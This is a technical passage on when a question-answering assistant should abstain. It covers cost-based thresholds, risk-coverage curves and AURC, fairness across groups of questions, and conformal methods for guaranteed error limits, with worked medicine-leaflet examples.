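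This assumes that the operator set the cut-offs using the check's own labels. An operator who instead had people label the documents carefully would conclude that answers with middle scores are right 92% of the time and would release them. But in use the check determines which documents are sufficient, so those answers would be right 87% of the time and the total would be −400. The labelled sample therefore has to go through the same check as the live questions.

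The middle group is only just above the threshold, and it stays at 90% or more only if the check passes no more than 7.5% of the insufficient cases. If the check instead wrongly failed a fifth of the sufficient cases, the total would fall to −340, because the assistant would withhold 110 answers that it should have given.

### Searching again

An assistant with insufficient documents can also search again, perhaps with different words or in another library. *CATWAY* (2026) states the standard rule for seeking more information, as it applies to robots that can ask a person to clarify an instruction. Asking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking.

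Suppose a search costs 0.2 in the same units as L and c, to cover the delay and the computing. If it succeeds, it turns the question into an average case with sufficient documents. The 600 such cases in the example are worth 240 − 90 − 50 = 100 in total, or about 0.17 each. If the search fails, the assistant abstains. With s for the chance of success, searching is better than abstaining when

0.17s − (1 − s) − 0.2 > −1

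which gives s > 0.2/1.17, or about 17%. If half of the searches succeeded, searching once on each of the 300 insufficient cases would raise the total value from −200 to −85.

A search can be worthwhile even with a low chance of success because abstaining is heavily penalized. If abstaining carried no penalty, the threshold would be 0.95, an average sufficient case would be worth 0.4, and a search would have to succeed half the time to be worthwhile.

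Searching can also be worthwhile when the assistant could already answer. An answer that is 92% likely to be right is worth −0.6, and one that is 98% likely to be right is worth 0.6. A search that might raise the likelihood from 92% to 98% is worth more than 0.2 if its chance of doing so is above one in six, provided that a failed search does no harm.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. When the models could search, their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. After an unsuccessful search, a model may treat whatever it found as evidence.

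Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining after one failed search in ten. The average loss from a failed search, not counting the search itself, then rises from 1 to 2.8, and the chance of success needed to justify searching rises from 17% to 67%. The system should therefore repeat the sufficiency check and reapply the cut-off after every search.

It also needs a rule for when to stop searching. Each failed search makes it more likely that the library doesn't contain the answer, so s should fall each time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while costs kept rising and correct abstentions kept falling. Joren and colleagues suggest using a sufficiency check after each retrieval to decide whether to search again or answer, but they did not try it.

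Estimating s for an individual question is hard. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) ran the same model several times on each question, with and without the option to search further. On 400 questions, searching raised the share of right answers from 69.4% to 73.6% and used more than six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). On a larger set, the gain from searching had a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points across questions, and the predictors they tested explained less than 2% of that variation. Past results helped to predict which questions the model would get right, but not where a search would make a difference, because a question can be hard with or without a search.

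Estimating the chance of success for each type of question or library is probably better than having the model judge each case. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) supports this. Models requested an expert's help even when this was certain to lower their score, and several requested it more often once there was a penalty for doing so. A rule based on each model's average accuracy did about as well as one based on its confidence in each answer.

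### Equal thresholds and equal error rates

Separate cut-offs can serve two aims. Fumera and colleagues use them to get the effect of a single threshold when probabilities are badly estimated. They mention that Yau and Manry had already used them in 1992 to give different classes the same error and rejection rates. These aims conflict more often than one might expect.

In another invented example with the same losses, the assistant gives 100 answers about common medicines and 100 about rare ones. For the common medicines, 90 answers are 99% likely to be right and 10 are 91% likely. For the rare ones, 10 are 99% likely to be right and 90 are 91% likely. Every answer clears the threshold of 0.90, so each is better for the user than no answer. But the expected error rates are 1.8% for common medicines and 8.2% for rare ones.

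The operator could make the rates equal by withholding about 89 of the answers on rare medicines, but people who take those medicines would lose answers that were worth giving. It could instead release 20 more answers on common medicines, each only 60% likely to be right. This would raise the error rate for common medicines to 8.2%, at a loss of 120 units compared with abstaining, and nobody who takes a rare medicine would benefit.

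Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, analyse this problem for decisions about bail and loans. If a given error does the same harm to everyone and the risk estimates are accurate, one threshold gives the best decision for each person. Error rates will still generally differ between groups, because they also depend on how far each group's cases lie from the threshold. Forcing the rates to match can hurt everyone. In one simulation in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), requiring two groups to have the same share of wrong positive decisions increased that share in both.

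The best argument for watching error rates is that an operator can measure them but cannot observe the true probability that an answer is correct. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) applied a single confidence cut-off to five image and text datasets. On one text dataset, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a dataset of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the cut-off rose, because the model was most confident where it was wrong.

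Jones and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the tube that doctors insert to drain it. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

These results are evidence against a shared cut-off on the score, but not against a shared threshold on the true probability. If the threshold t were applied to true probabilities, every group's selective risk would be at most 1 − t, and raising t could not make the remaining answers in any group less accurate on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a real case in which the same score corresponds to different probabilities for two groups. In Broward County, Florida, women who scored seven on a tool for predicting reoffending reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Applying the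 same probability threshold to men and women would therefore require different score cut-offs.

A gap in error rates is thus a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which cut-off is wrong, if either is. The answers just above each cut-off are more informative. If about 90% of them are right for both common and rare medicines, the two cut-offs apply the same threshold, even if the overall error rates differ. If only 80% are right for rare medicines, that cut-off is too low. The test needs many labelled questions because it uses only those near the cut-off.

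An operator can also set a ceiling on each group's error rate without making the rates equal, and some statistical methods guarantee such ceilings. A correctly applied threshold of 0.90 already meets a ceiling of 10%. With a ceiling of 5%, users of rare medicines in the example would lose many useful answers.

Different thresholds are justified when the losses differ. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this for decisions with worse consequences for some people than for others. Someone with a rare disease may have no specialist within reach, which raises c and lowers the threshold. But a lower threshold also means more errors for people who already get more of them. Jones and colleagues found that raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group when they had trained models to be about equally accurate on all groups before any abstaining. For a medicines assistant, the nearest equivalent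 is to add good leaflets on rare medicines, which would reduce both errors and abstentions.

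## The trade between error rate and questions answered

Raising the cut-off on a confidence score usually lowers the error rate, but fewer users get an answer. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among answered questions (selective risk) at every share of questions answered (coverage) that the score allows, so an operator can see how many more questions would go unanswered for each reduction in errors.

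### A curve from ten answers

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions from a labelled sample, and the operator sorts the answers from highest to lowest confidence score. In that order, they are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The operator then lowers the cut-off one answer at a time and calculates the share of released answers that are wrong.

| Answers released | Last one released | Wrong so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
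|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 0 | 10–40% | 0% |
| 5 | Wrong | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | Wrong | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | Right | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the curve, which ends at the base error rate of 30%. The curve jumps at each wrong answer, then falls gradually as right answers are added. A higher cut-off can therefore increase the selective risk. Reducing coverage from 70% to 50% withholds two right answers and no wrong ones, so the selective risk rises from 14% to 20%.

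With a useful score and a large sample, the curve is smoother and mostly rises with coverage. A useless score would give a flat curve, because rejecting cases at random leaves the selective risk equal to the base error rate at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies abstention to identifying molecules, uses this flat line as its baseline.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off. Chow had assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, but El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve when it has to learn from a limited number of examples. They focused on the case where at least one candidate rule is perfect. In that case, the system can keep every rule that fits its examples and answer only where all of those rules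 agree.

A system can guarantee zero errors by abstaining on some questions. If its list of candidate rules is finite, doubling the number of examples roughly halves the guaranteed limit on how often it abstains. If the list is infinite, the system must in some cases abstain on every question. A medicines assistant is in an even worse position because no rule can get the correct dose from a misprinted leaflet.

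In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv drew these curves for neural networks that classify images. They preferred the curve to Chow's costs because the costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they compared two confidence scores: the network's highest output, and how stable its output stayed when they switched off parts of the network at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and over 20% with the second. On two sets of smaller photographs, the two scores gave nearly identical curves.

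### The area under the curve

Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, known as AURC, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N answers:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R₁ is the selective risk when the assistant releases only its most confident answer, R₂ the risk when it releases the top two, and so on. For the ten answers, the area is 0.128. It would be 0.065 if the seven right answers ranked first by confidence, and 0.30 on average if the order were random.

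Franc and colleagues point out that the area estimates the selective risk an operator should expect if someone picked the target coverage uniformly at random. An operator who needs very few errors does not pick it at random, and the area can favour the wrong system. Here are two invented assistants, each tested on the same 1,000 questions, with the errors spread evenly within each block:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
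|---|---|---|
| Most confident answers | 300, none wrong | 700, 5% wrong |
| Remaining answers | 700, 43% wrong | 300, 88% wrong |
| Base error rate | 30% | 30% |
| AURC | 0.145 | 0.092 |
| Coverage with at most 1% errors | 31% | 0% |

The second assistant has a much better area, but with L = 99 and c = 0 it should never answer, because even its most confident answers are worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 each. The first assistant can give its 300 most confident answers for a gain of 300.

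The area also depends heavily on the base error rate. An assistant that got only four of the ten questions right but ranked those four first would have an area of 0.26. That is twice the area in the original example, yet with a 10% limit on errors both assistants would release four answers, all of them right. A common correction, the excess AURC, subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. This leaves 0.063 for the original assistant and 0 for the less accurate one. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) cite several studies showing that the excess AURC still depends on accuracy.

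Published areas may cover different parts of the curve. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on 300 problems, 63% of which the model had solved, and found that the original did not state the range of coverage it used. A perfect ranking of those problems scores about 0.01 if the area stops at 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 over the whole curve.

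Traub and colleagues object instead that the area gives too much weight to confident errors. An error near the top of the ranking stays among the released answers at almost every cut-off, so it counts in almost every term of the average. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.010. They propose dividing the number of errors by all questions, not just those answered, and averaging the result over every coverage. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place, instead of 29 times. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the three best scores changed on five of the six under the new measure.

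In one comparison, the system that was both less accurate and worse at ranking scored better on the usual area measure. The other system scored worse because of only a few of its 446 errors, which it had made with high confidence. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. An operator working at the strict end should therefore check the confident errors by hand, since a few mistakes in the answer key can determine which system scores better.

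For high-stakes questions, though, confident errors deserve a large weight, because no practical cut-off will catch them. The second of the two invented assistants also does better under the measure that Traub and colleagues propose, by a slightly larger ratio than under the AURC. This measure suits researchers who want to compare scores in general. For applications where some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area.

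All these measures also treat errors as equally bad. An assistant that is wrong about whether to take tablets with food can have the same curve as one that is wrong about the maximum dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own error penalty and averaged the total value of the responses over all coverages. Language models set the penalties by comparing four questions at a time and picking the ones where a failure would matter most and least. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but scored 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748 on the new measure, where 1 is the best possible.

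Those scores partly reflect the choice of questions, because a model should have declined half of them, and declining those earned as much as a right answer. Lei and colleagues also recorded only whether each model answered or declined, without a graded confidence score, so the results describe each model's behavior at one setting. Because the measure averages over all coverages, it can hide how a model performs at low coverage, as the AURC does.

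Measures tied to a target error rate are more useful to an operator. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a cut-off for each of several target rates and reports the average distance between the target and the error rate on test questions. This shows how closely the cut-offs meet their targets, but it doesn't include coverage, and with a target of 10%, an error rate of 6% scores the same as one of 14%. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage at a target risk and also checks that the error rate stays within the target on new data. For the ten answers and a limit of 10%, that coverage is 40%.

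### The least an assistant must abstain

A simple calculation shows how much abstention a target requires at the very least. Let m be the base error rate, a the target for selective risk and C the coverage. Among the answers it gives, the assistant may make errors on at most aC of all questions. The withheld answers can contain at most 1 − C, which happens if every one of them is wrong. Together these must account for all the errors:

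m ≤ aC + (1 − C)

Rearranging gives the floor on abstention:

1 − C ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

If the assistant would get 30% of all questions wrong (m = 0.30) and at most 10% of the answers it releases may be wrong (a = 0.10), it must abstain on at least 22% of questions. With a perfect ranking, it reaches this minimum because it withholds only wrong answers. For example, if 270 of its 900 answers were wrong, it would withhold 200 of the wrong ones and release the other 700 answers, of which 70 would be wrong.

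The ten-question example has the same base error rate, but the assistant has to abstain on 60% of the questions because the selective risk is 0% at four answers and never gets below 14% after that. The small sample accounts for 8 of the 38 percentage points in the gap, because with only ten questions even a perfect ranking would have to withhold three answers, since releasing eight with one error gives 12.5%. The other 30 points come from imperfect ranking, because the assistant scored one wrong answer higher than three of its right ones.

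The sample is also too small to show how good the ranking is. If the wrong answer in fifth place had been in seventh, the required abstention would have fallen from 60% to 40%. Even if the score ranked answers at random, the first four would all be right one time in six.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating the floor, the smallest share of questions a model must decline to meet its error target, before trying any method of setting a cut-off. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had an average base error rate of 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on the harder NQ Open. With a 10% target, the floors are 38% and 78%. No confidence score can lower these floors, so an operator who finds them unacceptable needs a more accurate model or better documents.

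The floor on abstention can't exceed m, the error rate when every question is answered, because withholding every wrong answer always meets the target. For m = 0.30, tightening the target from 10% to 1% only raises the floor from 22% to 29%. In practice, a strict target requires far more abstention. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. Reducing this to 4.9% required 4% abstention, compared with a floor of 1.7%. Reducing it to 0.9% required 21%, compared with a floor of 5.6%.

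The gap between actual methods and a perfect ranking is also large for language models. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had small models abandon maths problems partway through when success looked unlikely. One model solved 43% of a set of olympiad problems. When it abstained on 90% of them, 91% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. With a perfect ranking, all the remaining answers would have been right, and the model could have reached the same 9% error rate by abstaining on only 53% of the problems. These methods were partly meant to save computing, so they had less information than a method that sees the finished answer.

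However, a perfect ranking may be impossible. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) divide the shortfall into five parts: ranking errors, small samples, the limits of the model, flaws in training or a distribution shift, and uncertainty that nothing in the input can resolve. For example, if two equally credible leaflets give different doses and nothing else distinguishes them, the assistant cannot use a score to determine which answer is wrong.

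### Comparing systems at equal coverage

One assistant can appear safer than another only because it answers fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two hypothetical models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The first therefore gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. The second has higher accuracy over all questions, at 72% against 4.95%. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

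An assistant can reduce wrong answers as a share of all questions by withholding answers at random. If the assistant in the ten-question example withheld five answers this way, that share would fall from 30% to 15% on average. Its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, would still average 30%, because it would be no better at choosing which questions to answer.

Any single score over all questions has to assign a value to abstentions. As Zhang and colleagues note, accuracy counts them as errors, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts them as successes. Subtracting that share from accuracy values an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, avoids this choice but doesn't show how many questions the assistant answered.

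Researchers test methods that train models to abstain by comparing selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). A system with an adjustable cut-off has a curve of selective risk against coverage, whereas a model that decides for itself when to abstain usually has only one point. A fair test compares that point with the curve at the same coverage.

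In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, wrong answers fell from 75% of all questions for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 99% to 48%. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of questions, its wrong answers would have fallen to about 36% of all questions. Random abstention alone would therefore have produced about 39 of the 49 percentage points of improvement.

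The newer model still did better than that, but the fair comparison is with the 48% of answers o4-mini was most confident in, and the published figures do not include that comparison.

If the curves cross, which assistant has the lower selective risk depends on the coverage at which both are compared. Of the two invented assistants above, the first has the lower risk up to about 34% coverage, and the second has the lower risk beyond that. An operator should therefore compare them near the coverage at which the assistant would run.

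### When the average hides a group

Abstention can make the released answers less accurate for one group of questions even when the curve for all questions looks good. Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A cut-off of 1 withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the cut-off makes the released answers more accurate when most of the group's answers were right to begin with. When most were wrong, it makes them less accurate, because a larger share of the confident answers are wrong.

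In this invented example, an assistant gets 900 questions about common medicines and 100 about rare ones. The margins follow bell curves centred on 1 for the common medicines and −0.5 for the rare ones, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Medicines | Answers without a cut-off | Wrong | Answers with a cut-off of 1 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 16% | 470 | 4% |
| Rare | 100 | 69% | 38 | 82% |
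| All | 1,000 | 21% | 508 | 10% |

The overall error rate halves, but the answers about rare medicines become less reliable. They make up 7% of the answers released and contain 31 of the 51 errors.

Jones and colleagues measured such effects against a reference that releases the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, ignoring group. In the example, the reference would reduce the error rate for rare medicines from 69% to about 48%, instead of raising it to 82%. In experiments on images and text, real systems did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. The researchers had chosen datasets where models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

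A group can also lose out by getting fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a single confidence cut-off withholds more of their answers. The error rate can then look good because the assistant answers fewer questions for the people it serves worst. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar clinical problem. About 70% of its test cases belonged to the lowest grade, and a system that abstained on all the rarer cases would have high accuracy but poor safety.

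Abstention rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how school students will answer questions. At an overall abstention rate of 20%, the rate was 19–22% for each gender category but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the age pattern to differences in difficulty.

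Equal abstention rates across groups are not a good aim in themselves. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that groups have equal coverage at every cut-off only if the score is independent of group. Adding random noise to the score can therefore bring the rates closer together, but it also makes the ranking worse. For models that match images with text, they compare more even scores against this noise baseline to check whether they are better. On one dataset, an alternative score raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

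Separate cut-offs can protect a group from errors, but the assistant may answer far fewer questions. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues on science questions, adding cut-offs for each difficulty level reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points for the two models whose scores ranked answers well. Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups when the cut-off is strict. With a cut-off of 2 in the example above, the assistant would answer only about seven of the 100 questions about rare medicines.

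## Conformal methods and guaranteed error limits

A cut-off may look safe on a labelled sample only by chance. Suppose 100 answers in the sample score above the cut-off and all 100 are right. If 2% of such answers are wrong in the long run, a set of 100 will still contain no errors 13% of the time. An operator who tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the lowest error rate on the sample is even more likely to choose one that looks safe by chance.

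For one cut-off, fixed before anyone looks at the sample, it is easy to work out how much evidence is enough. If a share r of the answers above the cut-off are wrong, the chance that n of them in a row are right is (1 − r)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs so many right answers that a worse cut-off would match the record at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

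Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant's error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 answered questions with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Only answered questions count, so an assistant that answers 60% of questions needs a labelled sample of about 500 questions for the first limit and 5,000 for the second. If one of the answers is wrong, the minimum for the 1% limit rises from 299 answered questions to 473.

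### Exchangeability

These figures depend on the assumption that the labelled questions and the ones users will ask are independent draws from one population. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, can work with a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) defines questions as exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. An operator can meet this condition by shuffling a month of questions, labelling 500 of them and applying the cut-off to the rest. The condition probably fails if the operator labels questions in January and releases the assistant in June, after new drugs and leaflets have arrived.

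If 99 labelled questions and one new question are exchangeable and all their scores differ, the new question has exactly a 1% chance of having the lowest score. This is true for any model and any score. Conformal prediction originally used this fact to produce a set of answers that contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. A set such as "3 g, 4 g or 6 g" is little help to someone deciding how many tablets to take, and researchers have since adapted the idea to abstention.

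### Testing several cut-offs

An operator rarely knows in advance which cut-off to test. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for one with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts the labelled answers by score and starts with a cut-off in the middle, then halves the remaining range at each step. It calculates the highest plausible error rate from the number of answers and errors above the current cut-off. If this upper bound is below the target, it tries a lower cut-off, which releases more answers. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

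With 5,000 labelled answers, the search takes 13 steps. Any step could pass by luck, so each is allowed only a thirteenth of the permitted chance of failure. At 95% confidence and a 1% error limit, a cut-off with no observed errors then needs 554 answers instead of 299. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested targets from 1% to 6% on CIFAR-10 at 99.9% confidence, and the error rate on new photographs stayed below the calculated bound every time.

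Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. The operator lists the candidate cut-offs before seeing which answers are right. For each one, the test asks how likely such a small number of errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. A small probability is evidence that the cut-off is safe. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 questions, with a limit of 5% and 95% confidence:

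| Cut-off | Answers | Errors | Share wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 95 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 85 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 29% |
| 80 | 900 | 49 | 5.4% | 76% |

The observed error rate of 4.5% at the cut-off of 85 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%, because a cut-off with a true rate of 5% would do at least this well 29% of the time. An operator who looked only at the observed rate would still choose 85.

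The simplest way to allow for five tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by five. Each cut-off must then pass at the 1% level, and the lowest one to pass is 95, which releases 400 answers. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest cut-off, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here 98, 95 and 90 pass and 85 fails, so the assistant can release 600 answers rather than 400.

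Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because it cannot approve any unsafe cut-off without first approving the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order must not depend on which answers were right. The operator also has to skip cut-offs that release too few answers, since passing at a 5% error limit takes at least 59 answers, even if all are correct. In their abstention experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out any cut-off that released fewer than 25 answers.

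The failures these guarantees allow do occur. In another of their experiments, a system required to meet two error limits at once with 90% confidence broke them in 10% of trials.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler rule that limits an average loss. Write R(λ) for the average loss on n labelled questions at cut-off λ, B for the largest possible loss and α for the limit. The operator uses the lowest cut-off for which

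n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

For abstention, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a right answer or an abstention has a loss of 0. The condition becomes

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In the table, n is 1,000 and α is 5%, so the rule allows up to 49 errors. It accepts the cut-off of 80 and releases 900 answers.

The rule adds one error to the numerator because it assumes the assistant will get the new question wrong. Someone who could see all 1,001 questions could choose the lowest cut-off with an average loss of at most 5%. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at that cut-off is at most 5%. Because the operator assumes an error on the new question, the operator's cut-off is always at least as strict.

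The last step works only if a stricter cut-off never increases the loss on any question. Abstention meets this condition because withholding an answer can turn a loss of 1 into 0 but never the reverse. The condition also holds if some errors count for more than others. For example, an operator could assign a loss of 1 to an answer that overstates a maximum dose and 0.1 to one that understates it, then limit the average loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the condition fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator chose.

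The guarantee is also an average over labelled samples, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many operators each drew their own sample and set a cut-off this way, their average error rate would be within the limit, but some would exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each bowel polyp that a program missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over the limit.

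Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer a version for a single operator. For 95% confidence, the operator divides the sample into three parts, finds a cut-off on each and uses the strictest. The guaranteed limit is then about 2.7 times the nominal one, so a nominal limit of 5% becomes a guaranteed limit of 13.6%. They also describe methods that use the whole sample and give tighter limits.

### Two meanings of a 5% error rate

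Fixed-sequence testing released 600 answers in the example and conformal risk control released 900, both with a nominal limit of 5%. Part of the difference is that the second guarantee holds only on average. But the two methods also limit different things. The first limits selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong. The second limits the share of all questions that the assistant answers wrongly, and abstentions make that share smaller. The two are related by

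share of all questions answered wrongly = coverage × selective risk

At 20% coverage, a 2% error rate across all questions means that 10% of the answers given are wrong. At 5% coverage, the same error rate means that 40% of them are wrong. An assistant that answered 5% of questions and got them all wrong would still meet a 5% limit on errors across all questions.

An operator who wants to know the total harm needs the share of all questions that the assistant answers wrongly. If 100,000 people each ask a question in a month, a 2% rate means 2,000 wrong answers at any coverage. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is more relevant to a user who has just received a dose recommendation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, pointing out that everyone can see whether the model answered. The two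 rates differ most when coverage is low, as it often is for high-stakes assistants.

Selection with guaranteed risk limits selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, and so does *Learn then Test* in its abstention experiment. Conformal risk control in its original form limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, as does the abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. A method's name doesn't reliably show which share it limits. Kotte uses the name conformal risk control for a method that tests cut-offs to limit selective risk, and so do Salem and colleagues.

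*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) rewrites selective risk as an average. With a 5% limit, each wrong answer counts as +0.95, each right answer as −0.05 and each abstention as 0. The average is zero or less exactly when at most 5% of the answers are wrong, because 19 right answers offset one wrong one. But withholding a right answer raises this average, so the proof of conformal risk control no longer applies. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses such cases by bounding how far the chosen setting can move when one example is left out of the sample.

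### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to Gemini Pro, which answered without retrieved documents. The model generated several responses to each question and then compared them to find which agreed. The confidence score was the number of other responses that matched the chosen one. The operator sets the cut-off on this score with the formula above.

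The method kept errors within the limit in the experiments. On a dataset with long responses, it abstained much less than a method based on word probabilities, and on short trivia answers the two did about equally well. The score can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the assistant has to abstain on more of its right answers to stay within the limit.

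Xu and colleagues reverse the order of the choices by having the operator pick a coverage first, then calculating a lower bound on the share of answers that are right. Their confidence score uses the model's internal signals of how much its stored knowledge changed the response. On average over six datasets, 25% of the released answers were still wrong, though this was better than the alternatives they tried.

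Their bound is also less secure than they present it. The proof treats the share of right answers in the labelled sample as if it were the true share. If a model is right 60% of the time, a sample of 100 questions could easily contain 65 right answers, which would make the calculated bound too high. The earlier procedures account for this sampling error.

Other recent work still targets selective risk but tries to withhold fewer answers out of statistical caution. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* describes an earlier method, COIN, that sets its cut-off from an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several such guarantees without ranking them from weak to strong, and concludes that they differ in the quantity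 they limit and the decision rule they use. An operator therefore has to check what each method guarantees before comparing coverage.

### Filtering long answers claim by claim

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain one dangerous error. Mohri and Hashimoto, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), remove doubtful claims and keep the rest. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describe the steps. The system splits each labelled response into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For each response, it finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. It then sorts these cut-offs and picks one close to the highest.

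With 99 labelled responses and a target of 90%, the method ranks the cut-offs those responses need from lowest to highest and picks the 90th. By exchangeability, there is at least a 90% chance that a new response needs a cut-off no higher than the one picked. The system drops every claim in the new response that scores below the chosen cut-off.

The 90% is the chance that no false claim remains in the filtered response. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that it is not the share of claims that are true. A response with nine true claims and one false claim counts as a failure.

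Claim filtering counts an empty response as a success because it contains nothing false. Its guarantee therefore limits the share of all responses, including empty ones, that contain a false claim. Like an error limit on all questions, this guarantee is weak when coverage is low. If filtering empties 80% of the responses, a 90% guarantee allows half of the remaining ones to contain a false claim.

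Filtering can also make true claims misleading. Suppose an answer gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 4 g and adds that people under 50 kg should take less. If the system removes the second claim because it has too low a confidence score, the answer contains no false statement but could lead someone under 50 kg to take too much.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with a related problem in reasoning, where a step makes sense only if the steps it relies on remain. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to filtering more generally because it often leaves answers incomplete, and because using a language model to smooth the remaining text can introduce new false claims.

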